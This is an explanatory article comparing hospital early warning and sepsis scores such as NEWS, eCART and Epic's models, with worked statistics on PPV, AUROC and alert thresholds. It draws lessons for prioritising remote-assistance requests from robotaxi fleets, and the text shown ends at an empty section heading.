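# Hospital early warning scores and sepsis alerts: what their failures teach about ranking robots by urgency

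## How a score decides who gets attention first

An early warning score is a number, computed from a patient's measurements, that should rise before the patient gets seriously worse. Hospitals use these scores because each staff member covers many patients. A nurse looks after several beds, a doctor may cover several wards at night, and a single emergency team answers calls from the whole building. The scores help staff with triage, which means deciding the order in which to attend to cases when they cannot attend to all of them at once.

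Companies that run fleets of robots now face a similar shortage. Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, had about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one person for every 43 cars (Waymo, *Advice, not control*, 2026). The fleet had grown to roughly 4,000 by October, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026). When many of those cars need a person at the same moment, some have to wait. An urgency score is any number used to decide which patient or robot gets attention first.

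Software computes a score for every case. If the score is at or above a set threshold, the software raises an alert, which takes up someone's time. How useful the alerts are depends on how good the scores are and, more than many people expect, on how rare urgent cases are.

### Deterioration, sepsis and a robot's request for help

Clinical deterioration is a change for the worse that raises a patient's risk of illness or death. The scoping review *What Evidence is Available on Rapid Response Systems Across Europe* reports that it happens to between 3% and 9% of hospital patients. Warning signs usually come first. Among patients whose hearts stopped in hospital, 59.4% had at least one abnormal vital sign, such as pulse or breathing rate, between one and four hours beforehand, but only 13.4% had a severely abnormal one. Most warning signs are therefore mild, and many patients with mildly abnormal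 readings recover without incident.

Since 1990 hospitals have set up rapid response teams to treat ward patients who are getting worse. *Implementation of a Rapid Response System in a University Hospital* describes the earlier problem as more the lack of a reliable way to act on warning signs than a lack of the signs themselves.

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, is a common cause of deterioration. WHO's *Sepsis* (2024) lists signs including fever, a fast heart rate, rapid breathing and confusion, all of which have many other causes. Treatment works best when it starts early, so a few hours' warning could matter a great deal. *Global, regional, and national sepsis incidence and mortality, 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Global Sepsis Collaborators, 2025) estimated 166 million cases and 21.4 million related deaths in 2021. These broad estimates cover a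 pandemic year and include deaths in which sepsis accompanied another underlying cause.

Robots send their own requests for help. Seven companies with driverless vehicles described the process to US senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gave an unusual road closure as an example of what prompts a request. According to Motional, a robotaxi developer, a car that meets odd traffic controls at a pick-up point stops, then sends the remote centre a picture of the situation and a proposed plan. An agent approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes around a blockage. The car's software then checks its surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it can do so safely.

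In remote assistance, people at a distance answer a robot's questions or guide it when it asks for help. They do not normally drive it, though Tesla lets its operators take direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph.

Some requests matter much more than others. Waymo told Markey that its cars may send a request even when the software could confidently proceed, and that the software resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. Other requests hold a car in place until someone replies, as at some dark traffic signals, where Waymo cars wait for an agent's confirmation. Waymo cars sent far more of these confirmation requests than usual during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025.

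None of the seven companies told Markey how it orders requests when more arrive than its staff can take, though they said more about who answers them. Tesla's operators watch a queue, and internal software assigns them to vehicles. Waymo's agents return to a common pool after each request, and the company matches each new request to an agent with the right certification. When demand strains its staff, Zoox, another robotaxi company, can bring in more people, move sessions to another centre or cut the number of cars available to riders.

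### Ranking a queue and raising an alert

A score can rank cases, so that staff work down a list from the top, or trigger an alert, which interrupts someone when a case crosses a threshold. Hospitals do both. The review *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* reports that pop-up alerts that a clinician must acknowledge were the most common form of alert in real use. It also describes worklists that re-rank patients as new data arrive. CHARTwatch, the hospital system in *From compute to care*, runs every hour and uses one score both ways. It pages the doctors and the charge nurse about high-risk patients, and it shows every patient's risk group in the tool that doctors use to organise their teams.

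A ranked list always has someone at the top, even when nobody is in danger, and staff work down it as far as their time allows. The number of alerts depends instead on the cases and the threshold. Halving every score would leave the list unchanged but silence most of the alerts, because ranking needs only the right order, while alerts also need scores of the right size.

Robot fleets already have a queue, so ranking is the more natural use of a score there. But each vehicle's software also applies a threshold before it sends a request to that queue. If the threshold is loose, the queue fills with cases that don't need a person's help.

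### The basic measures in one worked example

Suppose software scores 1,000 cases, either patients or robots, and 50 are urgent. The base rate, the share of scored cases that are urgent, is 5%. If the software flags 30 of the urgent cases and misses 20, its sensitivity, the share of urgent cases it flags, is 60%. If it leaves 855 of the 950 non-urgent cases unflagged, its specificity, the share of non-urgent cases it doesn't flag, is 90%. The other 95 are false alerts.

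Staff now have 125 alerts to check, and 30 of them are true cases. The share of alerts that are true cases, called the positive predictive value (PPV), is 30 ÷ 125, or 24%. Staff must therefore check about 4 alerts to find one true case. This figure is called the number needed to evaluate (NNE) and equals 1 ÷ PPV.

Now let only 5 of the 1,000 cases be urgent and keep the software exactly as it was.

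| | Base rate 5% | Base rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases | 50 | 5 |
| True alerts | 30 | 3 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 2 |
| False alerts | 95 | about 100 |
| PPV | 24% | about 3% |
| NNE | about 4 | about 34 |

When the number of urgent cases falls by nine tenths and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the number of alerts falls only from 125 to about 103. Staff must then check about eight times as many alerts for each real case, but they might not notice the change from the number of alerts alone.

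The general formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Odds make the reason easier to see. At a base rate of 5%, the odds that a case is urgent are 1 to 19. An alert multiplies those odds by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), here 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6, which gives 6 to 19, or 24%. At a base rate of 0.5%, the odds start at 1 to 199, and multiplying by six raises them only to 6 to 199. To restore a PPV of 24% with the same sensitivity, the software would need a specificity of about 99%, which means raising about one false alert for every ten it raises now.

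Far more accurate tests have the same problem. In *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) describe an 18-year-old blood donor whose HIV screening test was reactive. The test had a sensitivity near 100% and a specificity of 99.5%. But only about 2 in 10,000 female students of her age carried the virus at the time, so the chance that she was infected, given the reactive result, was around 4%.

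Hospital base rates lie near the range in the table. Romero-Brufau and colleagues put deterioration on general wards at about 2 events per 100 patient-days. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports sepsis in 2.2% to 7.1% of hospital visits at four US health systems. Developers of early warning scores have aimed for a PPV between 10% and 20%, or an NNE of 5 to 10, according to *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages*. The invented software easily meets that target in the first column but falls far short of it in the second.

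The table does not include lead time, the time between an alert and the event it warns of. A true alert counts the same towards sensitivity and PPV whether it sounds three hours or one minute before the patient collapses. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the median lead time before sepsis ranged from 1.9 hours at one health system to 10.3 hours at another, though both used the same product.

Calibration is the match between predicted risks and what happens. If software gives 100 patients a risk of 10%, about 10 of them should have the event. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year heart risk that separated high-risk from low-risk people almost equally well. With a treatment threshold of 20% risk, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the other, which overestimated risk, would select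 206. A doctor who only sorted the men by risk would have seen little difference between the models.

### Why a high AUROC does not make an alert usable

Developers most often quote the AUROC, also known as the C-statistic. It is the chance that a randomly chosen urgent patient scores higher than a randomly chosen non-urgent one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.0. An AUROC of 0.90 means that the urgent patient has the higher score in 90% of such pairs.

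The comparison always pairs one urgent case with one non-urgent case, so the base rate doesn't affect it. The result measures only ranking, and even for ranking, 0.90 can be less reassuring than it sounds, because on average a tenth of the non-urgent cases score above an urgent one. That is about two places in a queue of 20 robot requests, and about 100 places among 995 non-urgent patients.

Romero-Brufau and colleagues compare two illustrative scores, Red with an AUROC of 0.93 and Blue with 0.88. At a sensitivity of 85%, Red has a PPV of about 11% and produces 16 alerts a day for every 100 patients. At a sensitivity of 70%, Blue has a PPV of 30% and produces six, though their own base rate implies nearer five. With 2 events a day per 100 patients, Red catches 0.3 more events than Blue but produces ten more alerts, so each extra catch requires more than thirty extra checks. Sixteen alerts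 a day is a heavy load by the standards of hospitals that chose their threshold with workload in mind. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* cites a Kaiser Permanente system that generated 2.8. A heavy load risks alert fatigue, in which staff respond less, or more slowly, because most alerts prove unnecessary.

The same thing happens in real hospitals, to a lesser degree. In the data from Wong and colleagues, the sepsis model had its highest AUROC, 0.92, at MetroHealth in Cleveland, compared with 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University. With the threshold at each site set to catch 60% of cases, the PPV was lower in Cleveland (20%) than in Oregon (26%), where sepsis was more than three times as common.

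Some statisticians think the complaint against AUROC goes too far. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) see no reason to call it misleading when events are rare, since it measures how well a model separates cases from non-cases and nobody should expect it to reflect the consequences of mistakes. They recommend reporting AUROC but hold that no value of it makes a model "useful", so they have little practical disagreement with Romero-Brufau and colleagues about whether to switch on an alert.

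In their view, that should depend on how the harm of a miss compares with the harm of a false alarm. Their example is surgery for ovarian tumours, where doctors often recommend advanced surgery once the risk of cancer reaches 10%. That threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each one that a patient needed. If nine unnecessary operations can be acceptable, an NNE of 34 might be tolerable where each check is a five-second look at a camera feed, but it would be far too high where each check takes a doctor away from another patient for twenty minutes.

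### Why hospitals are an informative comparison

Hospitals have dealt with these trade-offs for decades and documented the results. *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues, 2026) brings together 21 systematic reviews covering 343 studies and more than 39 scoring tools. Researchers have put many scores through external validation, which means testing a model on data from places or periods other than those its developers used. For example, the first sepsis model from the records company Epic did poorly in several such tests, including one at the University of Michigan.

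Researchers can test these scores because hospitals record outcomes whether or not a score flagged the patient. Each death, cardiac arrest or move to intensive care goes into the record with its time, so researchers can count misses as well as false alarms. Such records let Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compare six scores on the same 362,926 patient encounters in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*. The records are plentiful but imperfect, since hospitals differ in when they move a patient to intensive care.

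A harder test of a score is whether patients do better once it is in use. Pospíšil and colleagues distinguish the score, a number, from the system around it, which includes the people who must respond and the rules for when they do. They found that the scores were moderate to good at predicting death in the short term, but that the evidence that introducing them reduces deaths was mixed.

Robot fleets have no public record of this kind. The companies log their remote sessions, but when Markey asked how often vehicles call for help, Waymo and May Mobility withheld the figures as confidential business information. May Mobility added that companies' figures could not be compared without a common standard.

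## A score added up by hand against proprietary software at seven Yale hospitals

A nurse can work out the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) with a chart and a pen. Researchers compared it with three commercial computer models on the same patients, using data from 2019 to 2023 from Yale New Haven Health System hospitals in Connecticut. NEWS did better than two of the models and worse than the third, in which two of the researchers had a financial interest.

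### How the National Early Warning Score works

NEWS uses seven measurements, nearly all of which ward staff take anyway. Each reading gets from 0 points for a healthy value to 3 for an extreme one, and the total runs from 0 to 20. The points below come from the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), which describes the current version.

| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
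|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer; 25 or more |
| Oxygen saturation | 96% or more | 94–95% | 92–93% | 91% or less |
| Extra oxygen | No | – | Yes | – |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less; 220 or more |
| Pulse per minute | 51–90 | 41–50; 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less; 131 or more |
| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | Newly confused, or not fully awake |
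| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0; 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less |

A patient breathing 22 times a minute scores 2 points. Her oxygen saturation of 94% adds 1, and breathing ordinary air adds 0. Her systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual figures) is 105, which adds 1, and her pulse of 112 adds 2. She is alert, which adds 0, and her temperature of 38.5°C adds 1. Her total of 7 puts her in the highest risk band, although no single reading scored 3. A patient can total as much as 12 without a 3-point reading, which is the College's main objection to systems that respond only to single extreme readings.

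Because the bands have fixed cutoffs, the same patient with a pulse of 110 instead of 112 would score 6 and get a less urgent response. The score also counts extra oxygen separately from saturation. If a nurse gave her oxygen and her saturation rose to 97%, she would lose one point for the better reading but gain two for needing the oxygen, for a total of 8.

The total determines who comes and how often staff repeat the measurements:

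| Score | Minimum monitoring | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every 12 hours | Routine care |
| 1–4 | Every 4–6 hours | A registered nurse assesses the patient |
| 3 in any one measurement | Every hour | Urgent review, usually by a ward doctor |
| 5–6 | Every hour | Urgent review by a ward doctor or specialist nurse, who decides whether to call the critical care team |
| 7 or more | Continuous | Emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills, and usually a move to a higher-dependency area |

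Staff who are worried about a patient should call for help whatever the total. The College advises against using the score for pregnant women or anyone under 16, because their bodies respond to illness differently.

When the College launched NEWS in 2012, a score of 3 on any one measure was treated the same as a total score of 5. Later evidence from one large set of patient data showed that escalating care for every such 3 would have raised staff workload by 40% compared with escalating at a total of 5, while finding only 3% more bad outcomes. The 2017 revision, NEWS2, therefore moved a 3 on one measure to a lower band, though it still calls for an urgent review.

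NEWS2 also corrected a fault that could have harmed patients. In some people with chronic lung disease, too much oxygen makes carbon dioxide build up in the blood, so doctors aim for an oxygen saturation of only 88% to 92%. Under the 2012 chart, such a patient on oxygen with a saturation of 90% scored 5 despite being within the target range. Staff could lower the score by turning up the oxygen, which was dangerous. NEWS2 has a second saturation scale for these patients, on which 88% to 92% scores 0 and higher readings while on oxygen score up to 3. The other main change was to give 3 points for new confusion, which the 2012 chart had left out.

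### Where the score came from

Early warning scores were already common when the College began its work. Edelson and colleagues, who ran the Yale comparison, cite a score from 1997 and a 2001 study of the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). MEWS uses pulse, systolic blood pressure, breathing rate, temperature and consciousness, according to *Resuscitation in Oncology* (2026). NEWS added oxygen saturation and whether the patient was receiving extra oxygen.

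British hospitals had adopted many such scores and altered them locally, so a nurse who changed hospital might have to learn a new one. A College task force concluded in 2007 that there was "no justification for the continued use of multiple different early warning scores". The group that then designed NEWS set the points by reviewing existing scores and using its members' clinical judgement. Some of those members tested NEWS on almost 200,000 sets of readings from one British hospital. NEWS predicted cardiac arrest, unplanned intensive care or death within 24 hours better than 33 other scores.

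Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026) note in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* that NHS England now requires NEWS2 in ambulances and acute hospitals. Across eleven studies in their review, the odds of dying in hospital were about a fifth lower with the score in use, but the reviewers rated the certainty of that evidence as low. Seventeen of the 20 studies in the review compared results before and after a hospital adopted the score, without a control group.

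### Six scores on the same patients

The Yale comparison covered 362,926 stays by adults on medical and surgical wards at seven hospitals, from large teaching centres to small community hospitals. In 16,693 stays (4.6%), the patient deteriorated, which the study defined as dying on the ward or moving directly from it to intensive care. The study did not exclude patients receiving palliative care, so some of the deaths were probably expected.

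Three of the six scores, MEWS, NEWS and NEWS2, were simple sums of points. The other three were proprietary. The Epic Deterioration Index comes with Epic's records software, which covered 48% of US acute hospital beds in 2022. Hundreds of hospitals use the index, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024). It is recalculated every 15 minutes, but Epic had not published its structure or inputs when *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* appeared in 2021. The Rothman Index is an older commercial score. The fifth version of eCART, which AgileMD sells, is a machine-learning model that combines many small decision trees. The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared the Rothman Index and eCART but not Epic's index.

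Lowering a score's threshold can make it look more sensitive, so Edelson and colleagues matched the other scores to NEWS to compare them fairly. For the moderate-risk comparison, they set each score's threshold to bring its sensitivity as close as possible to that of a NEWS of 5, about 51%. For the high-risk comparison, they matched each score's specificity to that of a NEWS of 7, about 98.5%. They also lined up the readings in time and drew one at random from each stay, repeating the draw 100 times, so that long stays with many readings would not dominate the results.

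| Score | AUROC | PPV, moderate threshold | PPV, high threshold | Median lead time, high threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 17.3% | 23.3% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 8.7% | 15.8% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 9.5% | 19.1% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 6.9% | 16.6% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 6.3% | 14.5% | 1 hour |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 8.2% | 16.9% | 5 hours |

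The PPVs are low partly because deterioration rarely follows soon after any given reading. It occurred in 4.6% of stays, but the study's figures imply that it followed within 24 hours of only about 1.1% of readings. At the moderate threshold, the NNE was about 6 for eCART, 11 for NEWS and 16 for Epic's index.

eCART had the highest AUROC at every hospital, and NEWS was ahead of Epic's index at all seven. The Rothman Index and NEWS were close, with each ahead at three hospitals and level at the other. NEWS2 was no better than the original NEWS. Its changes made the score safer to use for some patients, but they did not improve its ranking of patients as a whole.

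MEWS had the lowest AUROC of the six scores, well below Epic's index, which means it was worse at separating patients over the whole range of scores. But at the high threshold, where an emergency team would act and the two had almost the same specificity, MEWS caught 27.6% of the readings that preceded a deterioration, compared with 24.2% for Epic's index.

Edelson and colleagues give two likely reasons for eCART's lead. Its method handles missing readings and readings that matter more in combination. It also uses dozens of extra inputs, including trends. Two of the most important are the highest breathing rate and the lowest systolic pressure in the past 24 hours, which none of the other scores uses. Trends help with patients whose readings are always abnormal. Someone with long-standing kidney failure or an irregular heartbeat, for example, may score points on NEWS every day without getting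 worse.

### What the lead times measure

Epic's index has a much shorter median lead time than the others, but much of the gap comes from missed deteriorations rather than late alerts. When a score never reached its threshold before a deterioration, Edelson and colleagues entered a lead time of zero. Epic's index missed 46% of deteriorations at the high threshold, so nearly half the values behind its median were zeros. The study's figures imply that it gave at least an hour's warning for about 93% of the deteriorations it did catch. The Rothman Index missed more than half of deteriorations, so its median had to be zero.

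The medians therefore combine two faults, alerting late and missing patients altogether. Staff need to respond faster when alerts come late, but catching the missed patients requires a lower threshold or a better score.

Very long lead times are also hard to interpret. At the high threshold, a quarter of eCART's lead times were 69 hours or more. An alert nearly three days before a move to intensive care may have been an early sign of the illness that led to the move, or it may have reflected a separate problem that staff had already treated.

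### Financial interests and Epic's reply

Dana Edelson, the lead author, holds equity in AgileMD and a patent on eCART that pays her royalties. Matthew Churpek, the second author, also receives royalties from an eCART patent. Both helped design the study, and Churpek worked on the statistical analysis. A National Institutes of Health grant funded the work. Six of the nine authors worked at Yale, and none of the six declared a conflict of interest.

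The Yale hospitals were choosing a product for their own use, so they had good reason to want an accurate comparison. But they began using eCART in January 2024, nine months before the paper came out, so by publication they also had a decision to justify. Yale New Haven Health (2024) gave the findings as the reason for adopting eCART.

The conflict of interest matters more for eCART's lead than for the finding that NEWS did better than Epic's index, although a company selling a rival product gains from both. The design could have favoured either the live scores or those calculated afterwards. The researchers calculated eCART and NEWS from stored records, whereas the hospitals' software had produced Epic's index and the Rothman Index during care and shown them to staff. If staff responded to a live score and prevented a deterioration, the study would count a correct warning as a false alarm.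 If they responded by moving the patient to intensive care, the study would count the transfer as a correct prediction even though the score had helped cause it. Results were similar at the four hospitals where rapid response nurses received mobile alerts and the three where they did not.

An Epic spokesperson responded in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic deterioration index falls short* (2024), citing a Vanderbilt University study in which the index was better than MEWS and NEWS at predicting deterioration three and six hours ahead. The spokesperson also pointed to hospitals that had reported better patient outcomes after adopting the index, and said Epic's customers can use whichever model works best for them.

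Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that Epic's index also appeared to do better than NEWS in a University of Michigan study. They point out that the Vanderbilt researchers counted calls to the rapid response team as deterioration. If clinicians could see the index when they decided whether to call, a high index could have prompted some of the calls, which then counted as correct predictions. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown how many calls the index prompted. Whether NEWS or Epic's index performs better seems to depend on the hospital and on what counts as deterioration, so a hospital choosing between them has reason to compare them on its own patients.

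A newer comparison, also by eCART's developers, is *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025). It reports AUROCs of 0.834 for eCART, 0.766 for NEWS and 0.704 for MEWS. All three are lower than at Yale, but eCART's lead over NEWS is almost the same (0.068, compared with 0.066 at Yale). NEWS did much worse in *Comparison of Early Warning Scoring Systems for Hospitalized Patients* (2020), which gives it an AUROC of 0.65 in California and 0.62 in Illinois for predicting death or a move to intensive care among patients without a suspected infection. Such differences make it risky to compare the AUROCs of different scores when they come from different studies.

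### Choosing a threshold from costs and benefits

None of these measures tells a hospital where to set its threshold. That depends on what an alert costs and what it achieves. Let p be the chance that a patient is about to deteriorate, B the benefit of catching a true case and C the cost of a needless check. An alert brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. It is worthwhile when the first is larger:

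p × B > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C, so the rule is to alert when

p > C ÷ (B + C)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C. At the 10% threshold that Van Calster and colleagues describe for ovarian surgery, a catch is worth nine needless operations, since 1 ÷ (9 + 1) is 10%. If a catch is worth 49 needless checks, the threshold is 2%. The idea goes back at least to *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), which applied it to doctors deciding whether to test or treat.

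Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, put figures on B and C for suspected ovarian cancer. They suppose that 95 of every 100 women with ovarian cancer die or suffer severe illness if the cancer is missed, compared with 15 if it is detected. The benefit of detection is the difference, 80. Unneeded surgery causes serious complications in 5 of every 100 women without cancer. The threshold for surgery is then 5 ÷ (5 + 80), or about 6%.

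A staff shortage raises the alert threshold even if the patients are the same. Suppose a catch is worth 100 units before subtracting w, the value of what the doctor would otherwise have been doing. The doctor gives up that work whether or not the alert is true, so a needless check loses w and a catch brings a net benefit of 100 − w. The system should therefore alert when the patient's risk, p, is greater than w ÷ 100. On a quiet shift, w might be 2 and the threshold 2%. If the only doctor covering several wards has to leave another sick patient, w might be 15 and the threshold 15%. A patient with a 10% risk should set off an alert in the first case but not in the second.

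Wynants and colleagues make the same point about health systems with long waiting lists, where false positives delay care for people who need it. They conclude that there is usually no single best threshold for every setting. The Royal College of Physicians, by contrast, insists that hospitals leave the NEWS thresholds unaltered, even when they build the score into software, but lets each hospital organise its own response. With common thresholds, a score of 7 means the same thing to an ambulance crew, a ward nurse and a doctor new to the hospital, but the thresholds can't take account of how many staff are on duty.

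The formula needs a probability, and a NEWS total isn't one, but the Yale data allow a rough conversion. Readings of 7 or more had a PPV of 19.1%, and readings of 5 or more had a PPV of 9.5%. Subtracting the first group from the second shows that readings of 5 or 6 carried a risk of only about 5%. That is the figure to use in deciding whether to alert at 5 as well as at 7, because the lower threshold adds only those readings. A hospital that orders urgent reviews for them accepts about 18 needless reviews for each patient who is about to deteriorate.

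### The trade at the moderate threshold

Edelson and colleagues also counted results by whole stays, checking whether the patient's score reached the threshold at any time before the first deterioration or before discharge. The last two columns below apply the formula to those counts. Both subtract a penalty for each needless alert from the number of deteriorations found. The penalty is one ninth of a catch in the first column, for a risk threshold of 10%, and one forty-ninth in the second, for a threshold of 2%. Dividing the result by the number of patients gives what statisticians call net benefit, as *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (2026) explains.

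| Score and threshold | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations found | Net catches, 1/9 penalty | Net catches, 1/49 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS 5 | 115,301 | 14,055 | 2,800 | 12,000 |
| eCART 94 | 73,761 | 13,989 | 7,300 | 12,800 |
| Epic 41 | 121,471 | 13,685 | 1,700 | 11,500 |
| NEWS 7 | 51,491 | 11,238 | 6,800 | 10,400 |
| eCART 97 | 46,682 | 12,711 | 8,900 | 12,000 |
| Epic 54 | 37,996 | 8,967 | 5,700 | 8,400 |

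At the moderate threshold, eCART detected 66 fewer deteriorations than NEWS but alerted on 41,540 fewer patients, or about 630 fewer for each additional deterioration missed. Over four years and eight months at seven hospitals, that averages three or four fewer patients with an alert per hospital per day and two more missed deteriorations per hospital per year. If each alert takes 20 minutes, eCART saves each hospital a little over an hour of staff time a day.

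Some hospitals might think it worth an hour a day to find two more patients a year. If they could have either score, they should keep eCART and set it to alert more often. About 1 in 107 of the patients eCART did not flag at this threshold deteriorated, so even checking those patients at random would find one case per 107 checks, rather than one per 630. Lowering eCART's threshold would probably do better still.

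Hospitals can still reasonably disagree about which score to use, because the counts leave out things that matter to them. NEWS is free, and a nurse can see which readings produced the total. Its median lead time at the moderate threshold was 31 hours, against 22 for eCART. The 66 is also a net figure, so the two scores may have caught different patients, and a hospital might care a good deal about which kinds of patient eCART would miss.

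They may also disagree about B. A score can detect a deterioration in the data without preventing harm, and Edelson and colleagues could not tell how many of the patients staff were already worried about. *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units* (2025) argues that a score has to add something to what is already clinically evident, or it may distract from clinical judgement. Losing the alerts would matter little if nurses had already spotted most of the 66 patients, but it could be serious if nobody was watching most of them.

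There is more disagreement over where to set the threshold on any one score. Lowering the NEWS threshold from 7 to 5 finds 2,817 more deteriorations and puts 63,810 more patients on the alert list, or about 23 extra alerts for each extra case. Lowering the eCART threshold from 97 to 94 adds about 21 alerts per extra case. For both scores, the higher threshold is better under the heavier penalty in the table, and the lower threshold is better under the lighter one. Two hospitals with identical patients and software could choose different thresholds without either making a mistake if only one has an outreach nurse free to answer alerts.

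Hospitals and researchers have taken both sides. Mylrea Lowndes, Mercer and Robinson (2014), in *Abandoning the National Early Warning Score in our district general hospital*, report that after Torbay Hospital in England adopted NEWS, noticeably more patients triggered a call for more care. Clinicians thought many of the calls were unwarranted and lost faith in the score. On the day of an audit, NEWS rated 46 patients as high risk at the hospital's own cut-off of 6. A commercial alternative rated 36 of them as high risk, and the three doctors had no concerns about the other ten. That was their own judgement of a single day's patients, so it is weak evidence that the alternative was safe. The paper is better evidence of alert fatigue, a harm that is easy to leave out of C.

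*A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (2026) also criticises NEWS2 for producing many false positives, and notes that it ignores age, frailty and laboratory results. *A single early warning signs (SEWS) system for recognizing clinically deterioration* (2025), by contrast, favours a system that calls the rapid response team at a lower threshold than the 7 points NEWS requires.

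*Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* (2025) measured the effect of one such choice on a 24-bed ward for older patients. Adding the single-3 rule to a score designed for frail patients found about one more true event every ten days, but also set off about 14 more alarms in that time. By the formula, adding the rule is worthwhile if finding the patient is worth more than 13 needless checks. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (2026) recommends that hospitals work out how the best threshold changes with the number of staff and intensive care beds available, instead of setting it from the model's accuracy alone.

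## The first Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic, whose deterioration index did worse than NEWS at the Yale hospitals, also supplies a model that predicts only sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals were using its first version in June 2021, when University of Michigan researchers published what they described as its first independent validation. In their data, the model missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, yet raised alerts on almost one in five hospital stays.

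### What the model computes

The Epic Sepsis Model is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each piece of information about a patient by a fixed weight, adds up the results to get a total, z, and turns that total into a probability:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Adding to z multiplies the patient's odds of sepsis, so one input with a large weight can move a patient from low risk to high risk. "Penalised" means the fitting method discourages large weights, which makes the model less likely to learn chance patterns from its training data.

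Epic built the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The encounters took place from 2013 to 2015 at three health systems, none of them Michigan's. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, the company says the model uses 50 inputs, including laboratory results, vital signs, medication orders and past hospital visits.

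The score runs from 0 to 100. Karandeep Singh, who helped lead the Michigan study, explains in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the score is the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. Michigan's software recalculated it every 15 to 20 minutes and raised an alert at 6 or above.

The University of Colorado's health system had a licence for the model by 2017. By 2021 Epic counted 170 customers using it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, and many of those customers run several hospitals. Wong and colleagues, who tested the revised version in 2026, note that health systems commonly adopt such tools without first checking them on their own patients. Ochsner Health, by contrast, ran a six-month local test and then interrupted staff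 only for patients in the two highest of four risk groups, according to *Alert to Action*.

### What the model caught and missed

The Michigan researchers examined 38,455 adult hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They identified sepsis using criteria that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Medicare use, and found it in 2,552 stays, or about 7%. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that the researchers left out stays in which the model could have sent staff an alert. Staff reactions to alerts therefore couldn't distort the result.

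The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's internal documents and in results it had reported with other health systems. The study's published totals give the full set of counts at a threshold of 6:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It alerted on 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Its PPV was 12% (843 ÷ 6,971), so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

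An NNE of 8 falls within the range of 5 to 10 that developers of early warning scores aim for, so the workload alone isn't a reason to reject the model. The larger fault is that an alert gave little information about a patient's risk. Someone with an alert had a 12% chance of sepsis, compared with 5% for someone without one and 7% on average. An alert multiplied a patient's odds of sepsis by about two, while the unremarkable invented software in the worked example near the start multiplied them by six. Choosing 18% of patients at random would have caught about 460 of the cases, a little over half as many as the model did.

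The NNE of 8 also assumes that staff check each patient once, at the first alert, and count any later sepsis in that stay as a success. If they checked every time the score passed the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 checks to find one case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model was also poorly calibrated, since one in 109 is a risk of 0.9% over four hours, and each of those scores was supposed to mean a risk of at least 6% over six hours. The two extra hours can't plausibly explain the difference.

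### The 183 patients whose treatment was late

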